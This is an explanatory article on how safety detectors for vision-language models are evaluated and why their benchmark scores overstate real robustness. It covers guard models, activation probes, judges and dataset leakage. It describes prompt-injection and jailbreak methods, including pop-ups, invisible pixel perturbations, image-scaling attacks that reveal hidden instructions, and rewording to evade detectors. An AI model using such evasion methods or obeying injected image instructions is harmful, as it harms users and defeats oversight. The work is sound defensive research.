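# Why safety detectors for vision-language models do worse under attack than their evaluations suggest

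## What vision-language safety detectors do and how they are usually tested

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and responds with text or, when it runs an agent, with actions such as clicks and messages. People use VLMs to describe photographs, answer questions about documents and operate software. Images also give attackers more ways to make the model misbehave. A user can put a forbidden request in a picture instead of typing it, and a stranger can plant an instruction in an image that an agent will later open. Someone with technical skill can also change the model's answer by altering an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

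*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides attacks on such systems by their goal. A jailbreak gets the model to produce content its developer's policy forbids. A hijacking attack, which most of the literature calls prompt injection, gets the model to do a different task from the one its user set. The paper's example of hijacking is a hiring tool that answers "Hire him" whatever the résumé contains.

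Developers train vision-language models to refuse harmful requests, but this training sometimes fails, so they also add detectors. A detector is any component that classifies an input as acceptable or not and can raise an alarm. Developers separately choose how the system responds to an alarm, such as by replacing the answer with preset text, trying to clean the image, or blocking the account. Papers that introduce detectors often report near-perfect scores, and judging those scores requires knowing what the detectors measure and what the tests contain.

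### How an image reaches the model, and where a detector can sit

A language model cuts text into short pieces called tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers called an embedding. A VLM has to convert images into the same form. *PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes the common design as three modules. A visual encoder turns the image into numerical features, an alignment module converts those features into embeddings that the language model can use, and the language model processes the image and text tokens together and writes its answer one token at a time. InstructBLIP, the VLM used in most of *PIP*'s experiments, turns every image into 32 tokens, regardless of its content.

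An attacker can optimise changes to an image more easily than changes to a sentence, because pixel values vary almost continuously while text changes only in whole tokens. A small change to an image's pixels, chosen to change the model's output, is called a perturbation.

A detector can sit at several points along this route. It can score the image and text before they reach the model, the model's internal activations, or the finished answer. The activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes the input, before it produces an answer. When the VLM runs an agent, a detector can also score a proposed action before the agent takes it. For example, the hiring tool might send emails by itself, and a detector at this point would score the proposed email instead of the résumé that led to it. The detectors described below all work at the earlier points.

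### The signals that detectors rely on

Guard models are the most widely known family. A guard model is itself a language or vision-language model, trained to label content against a written safety policy. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a text-only guard model from Meta, and *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to images. The vision model receives a list of unsafe categories, the conversation and the image, and writes "safe" or "unsafe". If the answer is "unsafe", it also names the categories concerned. It relies on what it learned from labelled examples, with about 22,500 prompt-image pairs for judging prompts and about 40,000 examples that include a response for judging responses. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) lists two later models: Llama Guard 4, which handles both text and images, and GuardReasoner-VL, which was trained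 to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) adds three from this year: NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety, SingGuard and Shieldstral.

Another family looks for a direction in the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. NEARSIDE, which Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector*, proposed, starts from pairs of inputs, one with a clean image and one with a perturbed image that made the VLM answer harmfully. It takes the embedding $e$ of the last input token in the final layer and averages the difference over all $n$ pairs:

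$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(e_i^{\text{attacked}} - e_i^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

The vector $d$ is the "attacking direction". NEARSIDE gives a new input the score $e \cdot d/\lVert d\rVert$, which measures how far its embedding $e$ lies along that direction, and flags the input when the score exceeds the average score of the training examples. This takes one pass through the network, about 0.14 seconds on the VLM LLaVA.

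HiddenDetect also works on hidden states but needs no attacked images to find its direction. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, collected words that VLMs use when they refuse, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unfortunately", and marked them in a vector $r$ that has a 1 for each refusal word and a 0 for every other word in the model's vocabulary. At each layer $l$ the method translates the hidden state at the last input token into scores over the vocabulary, $h_l$, and computes the cosine similarity

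$$F_l = \frac{h_l \cdot r}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

A high $F_l$ means the network tends towards a refusal at that layer, even if it later complies. The final score sums $F_l$ over the layers where a few safe and unsafe examples differed most, which were layers 16 to 29 in one version of LLaVA. Jiang and colleagues also found that the refusal signal peaks in later layers when part of a jailbreak is an image, and that attacks succeed more often when the peak is later.

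PIP relies on attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. It asks the VLM an irrelevant yes-or-no question about every incoming image, such as "Is there a clock?", and ignores the answer. It records how much attention the first word of the answer gives to each of the 32 image tokens in each layer. These patterns are fairly regular for clean images, and those for perturbed images differ enough that a support vector machine, a simple classifier that here draws a flat boundary between two groups, can separate them. Zhang, Xie and their co-authors trained the classifier on 5,000 clean images and perturbed versions of the same images.

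*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) detects adversarial images without using the VLM's internal states. It has the VLM describe the image, feeds the description to an image generator, and uses separate image encoders to compare the generated picture with the original. If a perturbation has made the VLM describe a dog as a fire engine, the generated picture will show a fire engine and its similarity to the original will be low. On the captioning model BLIP-2, a version that picks its components at random gave clean images a similarity score of 0.729 and images under one attack 0.504.

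JailGuard makes several altered copies of the input, eight by default, runs them through the target model and measures how much the answers disagree. The reasoning is that a small alteration often destroys details that an attack depends on but barely changes the answer to an ordinary question. Zhang, Zhang and their co-authors measured an accuracy of 82.90% on image inputs, though Huang and colleagues found its accuracy much closer to chance on their own images.

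### Harmful content, malicious intent and tampered pixels

These papers use "detection" for three different tasks. Detecting harmful content means deciding whether the material itself breaks a policy, as a photograph of gore or a hateful meme might. Detecting malicious intent means deciding whether the user wants something harmful, even if the picture is harmless. Chi and colleagues give the example of the question "how do I buy this" beside an image of several objects, where the right label depends on which object the user means. Detecting tampered pixels means deciding whether someone has altered the image to change the model's output, even if the scene and the question are both harmless.

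A detector that does well at one task can do badly at another. *SingGuard* (2026) tested guard models on images alone, with all text removed, and scored them by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only when a detector catches most of the harmful images and raises few false alarms. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.0025 on pictures of weapons and 0.1875 on pictures of violence. Another guard model, LLaVAShield, scored 1.0 on the same violence set, so those pictures were not especially hard to classify. Chi and colleagues had trained Llama Guard 3 Vision to judge prompts and responses in conversations, which are a different kind of input from an image alone.

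Conversely, detectors built to find tampered pixels can miss harmful content. PIP's training data label every unaltered photograph as clean, even a photograph of a weapon. MirrorCheck will probably pass a violent image if the VLM describes it correctly, since the regenerated picture will then resemble the original. This behavior is acceptable in a tool for finding tampered pixels, but it becomes a defect when an operator installs the tool believing that it covers all three tasks.

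Other detectors measure how unfamiliar an input is. JailDAM, for instance, learns what normal inputs look like and flags those that deviate. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) found that detectors trained only on harmless data tend to flag harmless requests as malicious because they differ in kind from the training data.

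### From scores to error rates

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. Two rates describe what follows. The true-positive rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Suppose a detector scores ten inputs, five of them attacks:

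| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of the attacks | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Scores of the harmless inputs | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the detector flags four of the five attacks and one of the five harmless inputs, so its true-positive rate is 80% and its false-positive rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 lowers these rates to 60% and 0%, because the detector then flags three attacks and no harmless inputs. Lowering it to 0.28 raises them to 100% and 40%, because the detector then flags all five attacks and two harmless inputs.

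Fares and colleagues set MirrorCheck's threshold where the difference between the two rates is largest. In this example, the difference is 60 percentage points at all three settings, so the rule gives no reason to choose one over another, though a hospital or a photo-sharing site would almost certainly have a preference.

AUROC summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five attacks and five harmless inputs make 25 pairs. The attacks at 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70 each outscore all five harmless inputs, which gives 15 pairs. The attack at 0.55 outscores four of them, and the one at 0.30 outscores three. The attack therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88.

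Papers also report accuracy, the share of all inputs that the detector labels correctly (80% here, at a threshold of 0.50), and precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks (also 80%). Precision depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the detector. In one test by Zhang, Xie and their co-authors, PIP flagged every attacked image and 10% of the clean ones. With 1,000 images of each kind, precision was 90.91%. With 1,000 clean images and 100 attacked ones, the same detector's precision fell to 50%.

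The rates also depend on whether the detector is checking prompts or responses. On Meta's internal test set, Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged 62.3% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 5.2%, and 91.6% of harmful responses at a false-positive rate of 1.6%. Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to the ambiguity of prompts that combine a picture with a short question. GPT-4o, which they instructed to do the same task, flagged 84.3% of the harmful prompts but also 48.5% of the harmless ones.

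### What the attacker knows

Test results mean little unless readers know how much the attacker knew about the system. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most send queries and observe the results. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the architecture but not the parameters (the numbers set by training).

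A VLM with a detector attached is two systems, and an attacker may know one without knowing the other. NIST's definition of white-box includes the defences, but papers often apply the word to the VLM alone. In the PIP experiments, for example, some attacks used the whole VLM and others used only its visual encoder, which an outsider can obtain more easily. The researchers called both kinds white-box, though neither took PIP into account. Chi and colleagues instead assumed an attacker with full access to the detector, which is realistic for a guard model whose parameters Meta has published. As a worst case, they also let the attacker know the harmful response that the guard model would judge. A real attacker would often not see that response, because the system hides flagged responses.

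### The usual test

Researchers typically test a new detector on a pool of attacks from published datasets and harmless inputs from a benchmark of ordinary visual questions. If the detector needs training, they set aside part of the pool for that, usually by a random split. They run the detector once on the rest and report AUROC or accuracy. These are fixed attacks, meaning that their creators made them without regard to the detector under test.

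Jiang and colleagues tested HiddenDetect on image attacks from MM-SafetyBench and FigStep. MM-SafetyBench contains pictures of typed words, generated pictures and combinations of the two, while FigStep contains forbidden requests written as images of text. The harmless inputs came from MM-Vet, a benchmark of skills such as recognising objects and reading text. On LLaVA, HiddenDetect reached an AUROC of 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.846 on FigStep. The evaluation of JailDAM used both attack collections and a third, JailbreakV-28K. Its harmless inputs came from a later version of MM-Vet, 80% of which was used as training data. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) paired MM-Vet with the same three attack collections as recently as this summer.

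Researchers who look for tampered pixels use a variant of the usual test in which they make the attacks themselves. Huang and colleagues built a dataset called RADAR, with 4,000 pairs of clean and perturbed images. They kept a pair only if two separate judge models agreed that the VLM had responded harmlessly to the clean image and harmfully to the perturbed one. They also split the training and test data by source rather than at random. The detector NEARSIDE had an average accuracy of 83.1% on LLaVA and 93.5% on another VLM, MiniGPT-4, but its results varied widely across test sets. On one of the three LLaVA test sets, it flagged only 43.0% of the attacks because the threshold from the training data was too high for that set. With a better threshold, it would have flagged 87.6%.

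PIP flagged 96.5% of attacked images and about 1% of clean ones when the test images came from the same photo collection as the training images and the attacks used the same kind of perturbation. On that collection, it flagged 97.8% of images attacked with a different method and 98.5% of those with perturbations twice as strong. It wrongly flagged about 10% of clean images from a different collection, and it caught 38.2% of attacked images when the perturbations were a quarter as strong as those in training.

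Results vary considerably even under the standard test procedure. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* tested HiddenDetect on LLaVA under the JailDAM set-up and obtained an AUROC of 0.827 on MM-SafetyBench, where Jiang and colleagues had obtained 0.997, and 0.577 on FigStep. The harmless inputs came from a different version of MM-Vet, but it is unclear from the published figures whether that explains the drop. In Jiang and colleagues' own comparison, MirrorCheck, a tool for finding tampered pixels, surprisingly scored 0.860 on MM-SafetyBench, which consists mostly of unperturbed images. This may be because images of typed words regenerate badly.

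Anyone who treats a score from the usual test as a forecast of performance in deployment takes on these assumptions:

- Real attackers will use the kinds of attack that are in the pool.
- Harmless traffic will resemble the harmless half of the pool, whether that is MM-Vet questions or everyday photographs.
- The two halves differ only in that one contains attacks, and not also in image style, source or wording.
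- Attackers will make their attacks on the same models as the test's authors did.
- Attackers will not learn how the detector works or adjust to its alarms.
- An input with the label "attack" would actually have worked on the VLM, even where nobody checked this as Huang and colleagues did.
- The operator can find a threshold that suits real traffic, in which attacks may be far rarer than in the pool.
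- The pool is large enough to pin down the error rates that matter. In the JailDAM set-up, the harmless part of the test comes to roughly a hundred inputs.

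## Defining the attacker and what counts as a miss

Several of these assumptions concern the attacker. An evaluator can make them explicit by writing a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, what it can change and what it knows. The evaluator also has to decide in advance which outcomes count as a miss, because failing to flag an attack does no harm if the attack would have failed anyway.

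### Writing a threat model

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairly complete example. Its benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, tests defences for web agents, which are VLMs that operate websites on a user's behalf. The attacker uses pop-ups to lead the agent into a harmful action.

| Question | What to specify | Answer in AdaptiveVPI |
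|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker want? | A concrete harmful outcome | The agent signs in, grants a permission or downloads a file at the attacker's direction |
| What can it change? | A whole image, part of a page, or text | A pop-up and the look of the pages it controls |
| What does it know? | Its knowledge of the VLM and of the detector, separately | The website, the user's task and how the defence works, but not the defence's parameters |
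| How often can it try? | The number of queries and the feedback from each | Up to 10 runs against the defended agent, with feedback from the defence or the agent |
| What must stay the same? | Limits on the attacker's changes | The task, the agent, the defence and the harmful action; the pop-up must look harmless |
| When has it succeeded? | The harm, and the absence of an alarm | The harmful action happens before the first alarm |

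The answer to the first question should name a goal other than evading the detector, since hardly anyone wants that for its own sake. In the hiring example, the applicant wants an interview. An attacker may instead want to cause false alarms on other people's harmless content.

How much of a web page an attacker can change depends on their role. The site's owner can change everything, but a seller can change only a product photo, and a forum member only a comment. A test that alters every pixel of a screenshot therefore represents an attack by the owner or someone who has taken over the site, and it exaggerates what an ordinary user could do.

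The terms white-box and black-box leave unclear whether the attacker knows the detector and what else the attacker has. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, collected definitions from published papers and found that some white-box attackers have the training data and others don't. In one paper, the black-box attacker has its own models trained for the same task as the target. It is safer to list each component (the VLM, the detector, the threshold, any hidden instructions and the image processing) and say what the attacker knows about it.

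A query budget also needs a description of the feedback each query returns. Ten queries that each return a written explanation may help an attacker more than a hundred that return nothing. Some systems give attackers no usable feedback, and others block an account after a few alarms.

The limits on what an attacker may change should follow from the attacker's goal. Bounding the size of a perturbation makes sense if the picture has to look normal to shoppers or to the user, but it makes little sense for a jailbreak in which the attacker uploads a picture that no one else will see. In both cases, the altered input still has to achieve the attacker's goal. Rewording an instruction until the detector misses it doesn't help the attacker if the agent no longer follows it.

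### Realistic attackers and worst-case attackers

Researchers disagree about how much skill and effort to assume of an attacker. Many published image attacks use gradients, which show how to change each pixel to move the model's output in a chosen direction. Computing a model's gradients normally requires access to its parameters.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that deployed systems rarely meet attackers who use gradients. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. A security company then gave them about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that its phishing detector had been uncertain about. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques known for decades.

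Their explanation is that attackers choose the method that works for the least money and effort. In a 2021 contest they looked at, teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Counting only queries would make the winners' attack look easier, although it probably took them longer. Of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none measured human effort.

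Apruzzese and colleagues also object to testing a model in isolation. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the early ones are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. These layers may block an attack that would have fooled the deep-learning model behind them.

Other researchers want a test to bound the worst case. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, concluded that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. AdaptiveVPI rests on the related principle that a defence should hold up even when the attacker knows how it works. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) offers a reply to the point about gradients by treating gradient search as a stand-in for an attacker who makes random changes and keeps whatever works best.

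The evidence that attackers avoid gradients is suggestive but limited. The phishing sample contained only pages on which the detector was uncertain, so a page that fooled it completely would not have been included. The evidence also comes from phishing and spam rather than VLMs. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove their claim. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites the same lack of evidence for network intrusion detection, where outsiders have neither the model's gradients nor an easy way to query it.

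Worst-case tests cover only the attacks that someone has tried. An untried attack might succeed more often, so the highest miss rate found is a lower bound on the worst case. Operators also can't use these tests to estimate how often such attacks will arrive.

The two positions lead to different tests. Testers who accept the economic argument start with low-effort attacks, such as typed instructions, rewording and pop-ups. They run these against the whole system, including its query limits and account blocks, and report the attacker's working hours. This estimates the losses from common attackers. Testers who want to bound the worst case instead give the attacker full knowledge of the detector and a generous budget, and report the most successful attack.

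Which test should come first depends on the deployment. If the detector is a guard model with public parameters, anyone can compute its gradients, so the evaluation should include gradient attacks. If the operator keeps the detector private and blocks accounts after repeated alarms, low-effort attacks should come first. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge. A worst-case test is still worthwhile when a single successful attack would do serious harm.

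### WAInjectBench

Attacks that take little effort can also be hard to detect. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 detectors on six published prompt injection attacks against web agents, and recorded who the attacker was, what they could change and what they knew. Four of the attacks need no knowledge of the agent's model, one needs the model's parameters, and one has versions with and without access to them.

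The benchmark contains 991 malicious and 2,707 harmless texts, along with 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images. Two annotators marked 601 of the malicious texts as containing an explicit instruction. The others are meant to influence the agent without one, for instance through a misleading form field. None of the detectors had been trained on attacks against web agents.

The table below gives true-positive rates for PromptArmor, which checks text, and GPT-4o-Prompt, which checks images. Both detectors use GPT-4o. The last column gives the rate for a combined detector that raises an alarm if any of the five image detectors does.

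| What the attacker adds | PromptArmor (text) | GPT-4o-Prompt (image) | Any image detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments with instructions | 60.7% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Pop-ups with instructions | 0.9% | 75.5% | 84.7% |
| Page elements with explicit instructions | 91.9% | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| Page elements without explicit instructions | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Invisible changes to a product photo | 40.4% or 0%* | 3.0% | 28.9% |
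| Invisible changes to a page's pixels | Not tested | 0% | 12.8% |

PromptArmor read the captions that a captioning model wrote for the altered photos. It flagged 40.4% of those with an explicit instruction and none of the others.

GPT-4o did well when it could read a plain instruction or see an obvious addition to the page. For pop-ups, detection depended heavily on the form of the input. PromptArmor missed nearly all of them because other text surrounded the instruction, but GPT-4o-Prompt noticed three-quarters of them because they changed the look of the page. The detectors mostly failed when an attack had neither an explicit instruction nor a visible change.

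The results in the bottom row look even worse alongside the false-positive rates. PromptArmor wrongly flagged about 0.1% of harmless texts and GPT-4o-Prompt about 0.2% of harmless images, but the combination of image detectors flagged 16.8% of harmless screenshots. The combination therefore flagged harmless screenshots more often than those with invisible pixel changes. JailGuard, one of those detectors, flagged 6.8% of attacked images and 4.5% of harmless ones. Better thresholds would not have fixed the detectors that use one, since their AUROCs were between 0.52 and 0.61.

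Training a text classifier on one kind of attack helped it catch only that kind. After training on some of the malicious comments, it caught 90% of the rest but none of the text from any other attack.

Liu and colleagues also rewrote the malicious comments by hand to remove explicit instructions while keeping their purpose. PromptArmor's true-positive rate fell from 70.2% to 35.7%. The main results give 60.7% for the same set of comments, and the reason for the difference is unclear. This attack required no gradients or computing power, so both sides of the realism dispute have reason to include it in a test.

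The unit of counting matters too. A web page usually contains several pieces of text, and one false alarm is enough to stop the agent. The combination of all the text detectors had a false-positive rate of 2.48% per comment. The pages in question held 6.7 comments on average, so if errors are independent, the rate per page is

$$1-(1-0.0248)^{6.717}\approx 0.155$$

An agent would therefore abandon about one in every six or seven harmless pages. A threat model for an agent should define whether an "input" is a comment, a page or a complete task.

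### When the detector and the model see different images

Products often process an image before the VLM receives it. They may compress the file, shrink it to save computation or replace a web page with a screenshot. A detector that runs on the original upload may therefore score an image that the VLM never receives.

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) reported a case in which this difference was dangerous. The security firm's researchers made images that looked harmless at full size but showed written instructions after a product shrank them. The technique worked on the Genspark agent and several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant on Android. The researchers also used it to steal a user's calendar data through Gemini's command-line tool, which they had set to approve actions automatically. Google's Vertex AI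 Studio showed users the full-size image, so even a careful user would not have seen the instructions.

SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* notes that the underlying idea is older than VLMs. The abstract for a later talk on the same work, Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), lists processing steps other than shrinking that attackers could use.

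A detector that reads only the full-size upload will probably miss such an image, however well it recognises written instructions. Placing the detector after the shrinking step helps, but it may have its own visual encoder that resizes the picture again. Compression or resizing can also destroy a delicate perturbation, in which case a test that scores the original files would count an attack that could never have succeeded. To avoid both errors, evaluators can send test images through the real product, save exactly what the VLM receives and run the detector on that.

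Screenshots create a related problem. In October 2025, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, written by Chaikin and Sahib for the browser company Brave, reported that an agent could pick up instructions hidden from its user in a screenshot. In Perplexity's browser Comet, one of the affected products, the text was too faint for people to notice. The detector and the VLM may receive the same pixels, but annotators who label test screenshots by eye could miss the text and mark the attack as harmless.

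A screenshot can also omit information that a detector needs. Some of the page elements in WAInjectBench did not appear in the screenshot, although an agent that reads the page's code would still encounter them. In AdaptiveVPI, the address behind a pop-up's button appears only in the code, so a detector that sees only the screenshot can judge the pop-up's wording but cannot check where the button leads.

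Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and to show users the image that the model receives. The firm considers it more important that text inside an image never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. An evaluator should include this confirmation step in the test, since an attack blocked there has not reached its goal.

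### Counting a miss

An attack should count as a miss only if the detector raises no alarm and the harm occurs. Many evaluations check only one of these conditions. WAInjectBench, for example, reports whether detectors raised alarms but not whether each undetected input would have misled an agent. Evaluations of VLMs without detectors report only harmful outputs.

An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. Two detectors protect the same VLM against the same 100 attacks, 55 of which would succeed without a detector.

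| Outcome | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm; the attack would have succeeded | 45 | 35 |
| Alarm; the attack would have failed | 15 | 40 |
| No alarm; the attack fails | 30 | 5 |
| No alarm; the attack succeeds | 10 | 20 |
| **Misses, counting every silent detector** | **40%** | **25%** |
| **Misses, counting every harmful output** | **55%** | **55%** |
| **Misses, counting silence and harm together** | **10%** | **20%** |

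B has a higher true-positive rate than A, 75% against 60%. But many of B's alarms are for attacks that would have failed anyway, and B misses twice as many successful attacks as A. The number of harmful outputs, counted whether or not an alarm was raised, is the same for both because it depends only on the VLM.

Multiplying the two rates doesn't solve the problem. For A, a 40% silence rate times a 55% success rate gives 22%, and for B the product is about 14%, which again puts the detectors in the wrong order. Multiplication works only if the detector is equally likely to miss successful and unsuccessful attacks. We have little reason to expect this, because a change that hides an instruction from the detector may also hide it from the VLM, and a clear instruction may be obvious to both.

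The evaluator therefore needs both results for every attack. One way to get them is to record a run of the VLM without the detector, then find where the detector would have intervened. AdaptiveVPI does this for its detectors, replaying each recorded run and cutting it off at the first alarm. An alarm is too late if the agent has already typed a password. The benchmark also measures how far the agent got towards the harmful action, which a single yes-or-no result would not show.

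The joint count should not replace the true-positive rate altogether. An attack that fails on today's VLM might succeed on the next version, and an operator may want alarms for failed attempts to block the attackers.

### Errors of automated judges

Records of an agent's activity can often show whether the harm occurred. AdaptiveVPI uses page addresses, the agent's actions and the requests that reach the test site. Written answers are harder to assess, and researchers usually have a language model, called a judge, label each one as harmful or harmless. The judge's mistakes then affect the detector's score.

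In the example above, suppose a judge labels a third of the harmless answers as harmful. This adds 10 false misses to detector A's total and fewer than 2 to detector B's among the attacks that raised no alarm. A then appears to have 20 misses and B about 22, so A's advantage almost disappears. A judge that overlooks harmful answers hides real misses.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful. When they had another model rewrite the answers in the style of a story, human labels stayed the same, but the share of harmful answers that one judge missed rose from 12% to 36%. They also altered the answers in ways an attacker might cause, without removing the harmful content. WildGuard, which had been the most accurate of the four, went from missing 2% of the harmful answers to missing all of them. With only 50 harmful answers,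 each one accounts for two percentage points, but that increase is far too large to be due to chance.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with more than 6,000 human labels on answers that four language models gave under five kinds of attack. One judge performed close to chance on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.64. However, people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already called harmful. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the judges would probably score better on a complete set of answers. For the same reason, the study can't show how many harmful answers were missed by the judge that selected them for labelling.

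The selection does show how often an automated "success" was false. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the 6,642 answers as harmful, or about 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside this number, apparently because it swapped the two percentages.) The paper recommends multiplying an attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirm. For example, with a precision of 50%, a reported rate of 60% would become 30%.

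A judge's false positives inflate measured success rates most for attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, an attack that fails 100 times still has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success. In one comparison from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relies on repeated sampling had the highest reported success rate but the lowest corrected rate.

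A majority vote among judges is not a reliable remedy. The same study found types of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. A similar problem can arise when an evaluation uses one guard model as the detector and a similar one as the judge. If both fail to flag the same harmful answer, the evaluation does not count it as a miss.

A judge's instructions also affect how many answers it classifies as harmful. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested 12 versions of the same instructions on one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share of answers classified as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but varied by only 2.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1. Most of the variation came from small differences in wording. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which version was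 most accurate.

Rewriting a judge's instructions may not make it follow an operator's policy. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they had already learned. A judge could therefore flag detailed questions about overdoses as unsafe even for a hospital that permits them.

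All four studies tested judges on text, and judges that also interpret images may behave differently. Evaluators can measure a judge's error themselves by having people label a random sample of its verdicts, including the "harmless" ones, for each kind of attack and each VLM. The largest share of this labeling should go to attacks the detector did not flag, because they include every joint miss.

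## Building test data that does not give the answer away

The attacks and harmless inputs in a test set usually come from different sources, so they tend to differ in many ways besides the presence of an attack. These differences can create shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the test data without being signs of an attack. For example, if all the harmless inputs are holiday photos and all the attacks are screenshots, a detector can score perfectly by recognising screenshots, but in use it will also flag harmless ones.

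The problem is worst when every dataset contains only attacks or only harmless inputs, because a detector can then predict the label just by recognising the dataset. Tests of image-text detectors often have this design. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) and the closely related *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) took all their harmless inputs from GQA, a collection of questions about photographs, and their attacks from elsewhere.

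An experiment in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* suggests how easy this design can make the task. Using the JailDAM set-up, the researchers built a detector that only measures how far an input's activations lie from those of 414 harmless MM-Vet examples. Although it was built without attack examples, it reached an AUROC of 0.994, against 0.955 for JailDAM. Such a detector can't distinguish a jailbreak from any other input unlike MM-Vet, so its score mostly shows that the attack collections don't resemble MM-Vet.

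### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this kind of overlap between training and test data inflates scores. The study covers only text and combines 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. For the main test, Fomin merged two similar datasets, which left six datasets with only attacks, five with only harmless prompts and six with both. The detectors were probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a language model's activations. Fomin used four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

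The usual way to test such a probe is five-fold cross-validation. The researcher shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, and tests the probe on each part after training it on the other four. Every dataset then appears in both the training and the test data. A leave-one-dataset-out test instead removes a whole dataset $D_i$ from the full collection $\mathcal{D}$, trains the classifier $f$ on the rest and tests it on the dataset it has not seen:

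$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\, D_i\right)$$

The researcher repeats this, leaving out each dataset in turn. The metric can be accuracy or AUROC, but a dataset that contains only attacks has no AUROC of its own. Fomin therefore also pooled the scores from all the left-out datasets and computed a single AUROC.

On the model Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test, a gap of 8.4 percentage points. The gap was 8.0 points on Gemma-3-27B, and 15.4 and 16.5 points on two smaller Qwen models. All four probes had scored above 0.99 in cross-validation, which gave no hint of these differences. Official test sets were no better as a warning, since they come from the same sources as the training data. On the six datasets that have one, the Llama probe's AUROC was 0.997, but its accuracy fell on all six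 when Fomin left the whole dataset out of training:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy on its official test set | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacking and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
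| SafeGuard | Manipulated context and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Overridden instructions and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little. The Enron result is perhaps the most worrying for an operator. Those emails are all harmless, but the probe wrongly flagged 17.4% of them when it had not trained on Enron emails, compared with 0.8% when it had.

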